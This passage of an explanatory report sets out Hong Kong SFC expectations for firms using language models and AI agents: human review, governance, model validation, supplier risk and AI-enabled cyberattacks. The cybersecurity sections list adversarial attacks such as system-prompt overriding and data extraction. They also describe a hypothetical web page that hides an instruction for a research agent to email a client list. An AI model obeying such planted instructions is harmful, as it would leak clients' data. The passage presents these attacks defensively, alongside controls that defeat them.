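Leung also said firms could start by giving agents more autonomy in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes and monitoring. Investment advice to clients, portfolio decisions and trade execution need stricter safeguards according to their risk. The invented broker might therefore let the agent collect filings largely on its own but require an analyst's approval before it emails a report, since nobody can reliably recall an email.

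The guidance will draw on the survey and on trials in the GenA.I. Sandbox++, the expanded version of the HKMA's sandbox. Cheng (2026) reports in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses in areas including risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience. These trials could show the SFC where agents fail and which controls catch the failures, which is hard to learn from a survey of firms' own answers. But firms that volunteer for supervised trials may be more careful than others.

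Leung's statement does not by itself conflict with the 2024 circular. The human-review measure covers output that reaches the user, and the main text does not require firms to check every step that led to it. Separately, the SFC went further in the survey announcement, saying that controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and that it would not require human approval of every output or action. Read literally, this is looser than the 2024 measure for high-risk uses.

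The two positions are compatible if the newer statement describes AI in general and the stricter rule remains for advice, recommendations and research. Remarks by the SFC's chairman, Kelvin Wong, support that reading. According to 证券时报, he said on 30 October that firms must keep genuine and effective human oversight of major decisions involving clients' interests, investments, risk-taking or compliance. But the SFC has said it will re-examine human oversight of increasingly autonomous workflows, so the 2024 wording may change.

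The authorities responsible for banks are also addressing AI agents. Financial Secretary Paul Chan said on 2 November that institutions remain responsible for the tasks agents carry out, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, announced an expert group on agentic finance and a discussion paper on banks' use of agents. Lai (2026) reported on 25 November in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry had welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, probably the one Yue had announced, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance.

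The SFC does not appear to have issued its own guidance on AI agents by early December 2026. Until it does, a licensed corporation whose AI agent advises clients should still have a person check the advice before the client receives it.

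## The four core principles

Human review is one of many controls in the circular. The SFC groups most of the others under four core principles, which apply to both low-risk and high-risk uses.

### Principle 1: senior management responsibilities

Principle 1 makes senior management responsible for a language model throughout its life, so that a sales or research team does not start using one before anyone responsible for risk has looked at it. In the circular's main text, reprinted in a ComplianceDirect newsletter, the SFC expects senior managers to put effective policies, procedures and internal controls in place and to ensure that "suitably qualified and experienced individuals" oversee the model.

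Responsible staff in business, risk, compliance and technology need both relevant technical competence and knowledge of the business in which the firm uses the model. The legal and compliance function should assess whether a model could cause the firm to break other rules. Senior managers should understand a model's limitations and ensure that it suits its intended use, but they need not know how to build one. For example, a model that summarises English company reports well may do badly with Chinese ones, and a manager who approves it for both should know that.

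The law firm Debevoise suggests organising this through a committee drawn from several departments, which would approve AI tools and uses. It also recommends training, which the SFC does not explicitly require.

A firm stays responsible even if it leaves validation to its group's head office. For high-risk uses, it also needs enough management oversight and should itself keep monitoring how it uses the model. A firm would be unwise to accept head office's validation report without reading it, because head office may have tested the model on different products and clients.

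The main text does not list the documents a firm should keep under this principle. A firm would probably need to show who approved each model and for what use, which staff are responsible for it, and what compliance concluded. 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026) reports a broader test that the SFC's chairman, Kelvin Wong, gave in a speech on 30 October 2026. Wong said that boards and senior managers should know where their firm uses AI and what judgements it makes. He said management should also be able to explain to clients and regulators why the firm uses AI, how it manages the risks and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

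The main objection to Principle 1 is the cost of expertise. DigiconAsia points out that senior managers are unlikely to know the technology better than their staff or to be close to its daily use, so firms will have to train people or hire them. Debevoise expects some firms to need significantly larger compliance budgets. Neither source estimates the cost, but the burden is likely to be heaviest for small independent firms, where one person may handle both risk and compliance.

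In Principle 2, the phrase "where practicable" can excuse a small firm from keeping separate teams to build and validate a model. Principle 1 does not contain the phrase, so for the competence requirement a small firm has to rely on the circular's general proportionality clause and on the word "relevant". The requirement can reasonably be read to mean that staff need enough knowledge for the use in question and that a team can have it collectively. On that reading, a ten-person fund manager that uses an unmodified tool to summarise announcements would not need a data scientist.

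That answers the objection for simple, low-risk uses, but it does not help much if the same fund manager wants a model to draft research for clients. Somebody must still judge whether the validation was good enough, and a smaller firm does not have less of that work. The main text does not address whether a firm can use outside experts. In a later circular on cybersecurity, the SFC told firms to seek help from outside IT specialists where necessary, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Using consultants for AI models therefore seems acceptable, as long as someone inside the firm can understand and question their advice. In 2024 the SFC also promised to consider how to help firms build their capacity to use language models.

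### Principle 2: AI model risk management

Principle 2 addresses the risk that a model is wrong, biased or unsuitable when the firm adopts it, or becomes so later. People who build a model may miss its flaws or be reluctant to report them, so the SFC wants other people to check it where practicable. DigiconAsia advises firms to use validators who took no part in the design or testing, but omits "where practicable". A firm with only one AI engineer could ask a risk officer or an outside specialist to check the engineer's work. If it can do neither, it should at least record why and what it did instead.

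The SFC expects "adequate validation" before a firm approves a model and again after material changes to its design, assumptions, input, calculations or output. Validation should include tests of the cybersecurity and data controls around the model. The main text does not define "adequate". DigiconAsia suggests that the frequency of validation will be a key part of adequacy, but the content of the tests matters at least as much, because a firm learns very little from asking its chatbot the same few easy questions every month.

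The duty to revalidate also covers changes made by others. A supplier may update a model it hosts, which can change how the firm's product behaves. Firms therefore have good reason to ask suppliers for notice of updates, and to rerun a standard set of questions in case no notice comes.

The end-to-end test should include any document retrieval, content filters and prompt management software. Suppose the model in the hypothetical broker's research tool summarises company filings accurately, but the retrieval software sometimes gives it last year's filing. The model would pass a test on its own, and the error would appear only when the broker tested the two together.

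After approval, the firm should keep checking that the model remains fit for its purpose. The SFC specifically mentions checking when market dynamics or the economic regime change, and when a new dataset is added to fine-tune the model. Debevoise recommends also checking for "scope creep", in which staff gradually use a tool for things the firm never approved. For instance, a firm might approve a summarising tool on condition that nobody enters confidential data, and find six months later that staff routinely do.

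The SFC is more explicit about records here than under Principle 1. A firm should document the results of its validation, ongoing review and monitoring, and any testing and calibration. It would be sensible to keep the test questions and the model version too, because a score is hard to interpret without them.

The SFC also warned that products sold as eliminating or avoiding hallucination are "found to have limitations" and told firms to assess their reliability thoroughly. The main text does not name any products or cite evidence for this finding. The warning is reasonable because a system that draws on real documents can still pick the wrong document or misread the right one. A vendor's demonstration only shows how the product handles the vendor's examples, so firms should test it on their own documents and include questions those documents cannot answer, to see whether the system invents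 a reply.

Principle 2 is different from a later SFC proposal with a similar name. On 14 July 2025 the SFC consulted on general principles for model risk management as part of changes to its capital rules. According to Tanner De Witt's *SFC Consultation Conclusions and Consultation Proposal on Financial Resources Rules*, the proposal concerned firms that seek approval to use internal models under those rules. Allen (2025), in *SFC’s consultation on financial risk rules*, described it as especially relevant to firms involved in over-the-counter derivatives. The SFC does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Firms should not treat the proposal as guidance on validating a chatbot.

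### Principle 3: cybersecurity and data risk management

Language models give attackers new targets. The SFC describes four kinds of "adversarial attack", in which someone manipulates a model or exploits its weaknesses:

- stealing or inferring confidential information from the model's training data
- tricking the model into giving incorrect or misaligned answers
- overriding the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model
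- running malicious code remotely

A firm's defences should cover the model and the data used to train or fine-tune it. The firm should also periodically conduct adversarial testing, attacking its own model to find weaknesses. The words "to the extent practicable" qualify this testing duty, so a small firm that rents a model from a supplier can probably run simpler tests than a bank-owned broker with a security team. The duty to encrypt non-public data in storage and in transit has no such qualifier.

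The firm should be able to detect an intrusion promptly and suspend the model where appropriate. A firm that depends on a model will hesitate to switch it off, so the duty to suspend relies on the contingency plans under Principle 4.

Employees can also leak data without any attacker inside the firm's systems. Models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. If an employee pastes a client's portfolio into a public chatbot and the supplier trains on users' conversations, an outsider might extract the details. The SFC therefore expects firms to have controls on the confidential information that people or other systems feed into a model, and to keep those controls effective throughout the model's life, including when the firm retires it. It also warns about browser extensions that use language models, particularly if staff can install them easily.

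The duty on training data is harder to apply. The SFC expects firms to "ensure the quality of the data used to train" a model and to find and reduce biases that may materially affect their uses of it. This adds to an earlier SFC circular on data risk management and the Privacy Commissioner's framework. But a firm that buys a model usually cannot inspect the supplier's training data, and the main text does not qualify this duty with "to the extent practicable". The workable reading is that a firm should check any data it adds and test the finished product for bias. Firms need to test for bias anyway, because even with good data, it can come from the developer's assumptions and design choices.

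To show that it complies with Principle 3, a firm would want records of its adversarial tests and of what it fixed afterwards. It should also be able to show how it controls what staff enter into models and who has authority to suspend a model.

### The June 2026 circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 2 June 2026 the SFC issued another circular, on attackers who use AI. The most advanced models can find security flaws that a program's developers missed, and can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. They also shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited, so firms have less time to install a fix.

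Cyberattack incidents in Hong Kong rose by 27% in 2025, from 12,536 to 15,877, according to the SFC's announcement in Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026). These are overall figures for Hong Kong, so they do not show how many attackers used AI or how many targeted securities firms.

The new circular builds on Principle 3 and on the supplier duties in Principle 4, but it has a wider reach:

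| | November 2024 circular | June 2026 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Risks from the language models a firm uses | Attackers who use AI against firms |
| Firms covered | Licensed corporations that use language models in their regulated activities | Licensed corporations, SFC-licensed virtual asset service providers and their associated entities, whether or not they use AI |
| How the controls scale | With the impact and risk of each use | With the firm's business, size, complexity, reliance on technology and exposure to cyber risks |
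| Inventory | Suppliers' software | All technology assets, including hardware, databases and cloud services |
| Named manager | None in the main text | The Manager-In-Charge of Information Technology |

The June circular covers five areas: fixing known flaws, restricting access, detecting threats, managing suppliers, and responding to incidents. Its appendix contains examples of controls in each area. Most firms should consider these in light of their own circumstances. According to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the SFC generally expects three groups to implement all of them:

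- firms engaged in electronic trading, particularly large retail brokers
- licensed depositaries of SFC-authorised investment funds
- virtual asset trading platforms

The word "particularly" suggests that the first group also includes smaller online brokers. Membership depends on a firm's type of business, not its use of AI. An online broker is therefore in the strictest category even if it uses no language models, while a private equity firm with an elaborate AI research tool probably is not.

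Some of the controls suit language models and AI agents especially well. Charltons reports that firms should treat outside content as potentially hostile and stop it from directly changing a system's instructions or triggering privileged actions. They should also limit the permissions of connected tools and use "maker-checker" controls for high-impact actions, in which one person starts the action and another approves it. Suppose the invented broker's research agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to email the client list to a stranger. If the agent cannot access the client list, or cannot send emails without approval, the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction.

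The SFC said it would conduct thematic reviews of firms' preparedness and take supervisory action where appropriate. On 2 November 2026, Leung said the SFC would also draw up a cybersecurity framework with basic requirements for all licensed institutions and stricter ones for those with higher risks, according to 金融界. Such a framework could make the June circular's two levels of expectation more permanent.

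### Principle 4: Third Party Provider risk management

The SFC expects a firm that buys a language model to exercise due skill, care and diligence when it chooses the supplier, and to keep monitoring the supplier afterwards. The firm should assess whether the supplier has the skills, expertise, resources and controls to deliver an acceptable product. DigiconAsia notes that firms will need to review their existing suppliers as well as new ones.

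Suppliers may disclose little about how they trained and tested their models, and a small broker has little power to make them disclose more. A&O Shearman wrote that the SFC, despite giving examples, may need to clarify what due diligence and monitoring it expects.

The SFC anticipated that a firm might have to validate a supplier's model with "limited transparency or information on hand". In that case, the firm should assess, "to the extent practicable", whether the supplier manages model risk effectively. It should also assess whether the model's output and performance are appropriate for the firm's own uses. The SFC did not apply the qualifier to this second assessment, so a firm can accept some gaps in what it knows about the supplier but must still test the product.

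This answers the objection well for ordinary accuracy, because a broker can compare a model's summaries with the original filings without knowing how the supplier trained the model. The answer is much weaker for problems that output tests seldom reveal, such as personal data that the model has memorised, copyright infringement in the training data, or a harmful reply that only an unusual prompt produces. The qualifier excuses the firm from obtaining information it cannot get, but the risk to its clients remains. The main text also does not specify how little information is too little. If a supplier reveals almost nothing, the cautious course is to keep its model away from high-risk uses or find another supplier.

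Open-source models may have no identifiable supplier to investigate. In that case, or where supplier checks are otherwise impracticable, the firm should still apply the other relevant requirements, including Model Management and, if it customises the model, Model Development. A firm that runs its own copy of the model can decide when to update it, but may have nobody to call when the model fails and nobody to compensate it if a third party sues.

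A supplier may have broken privacy or intellectual property law when it built the model. The firm should assess whether such a breach could materially harm it or its uses of the model, and whether the supplier has measures to protect or indemnify it against resulting legal claims. The SFC does not require an indemnity. An indemnity would at most cover the firm's losses, and the firm would still be accountable to the SFC for its own conduct.

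The firm and the supplier should also be clear about who manages which cybersecurity risks. A useful contract would specify who fixes a newly discovered flaw and how quickly the supplier must report a breach. Debevoise suggests that firms prepare standard questions and contract terms for AI suppliers, although each firm must still decide which suppliers and kinds of AI to cover.

One AI system may contain software from several companies. The SFC's examples include vector stores, which are databases that help software find passages with similar meanings, and orchestration tools, which coordinate the steps of a task. A firm that uses such outside software or data to develop and deploy a supplier's model should assess each component for security weaknesses and the risk of data leaks. It should also keep an inventory of suppliers' software so that it can quickly find out whether a reported flaw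 affects it. The June 2026 circular set a more exact standard for firms' wider asset inventories, which Gibson Dunn describes as keeping the inventories current enough for same-day decisions.

Finally, firms should assess how much they and their clients depend on a supplier's service, and make contingency plans for losing it, particularly for critical operations. A second supplier may not be an independent backup, because only a few companies provide the underlying models and two products with different names may run on the same one. The invented broker could direct its chatbot's users to a telephone line during an outage. Its analysts could write research themselves, if the broker still employs enough people who know how to do it.
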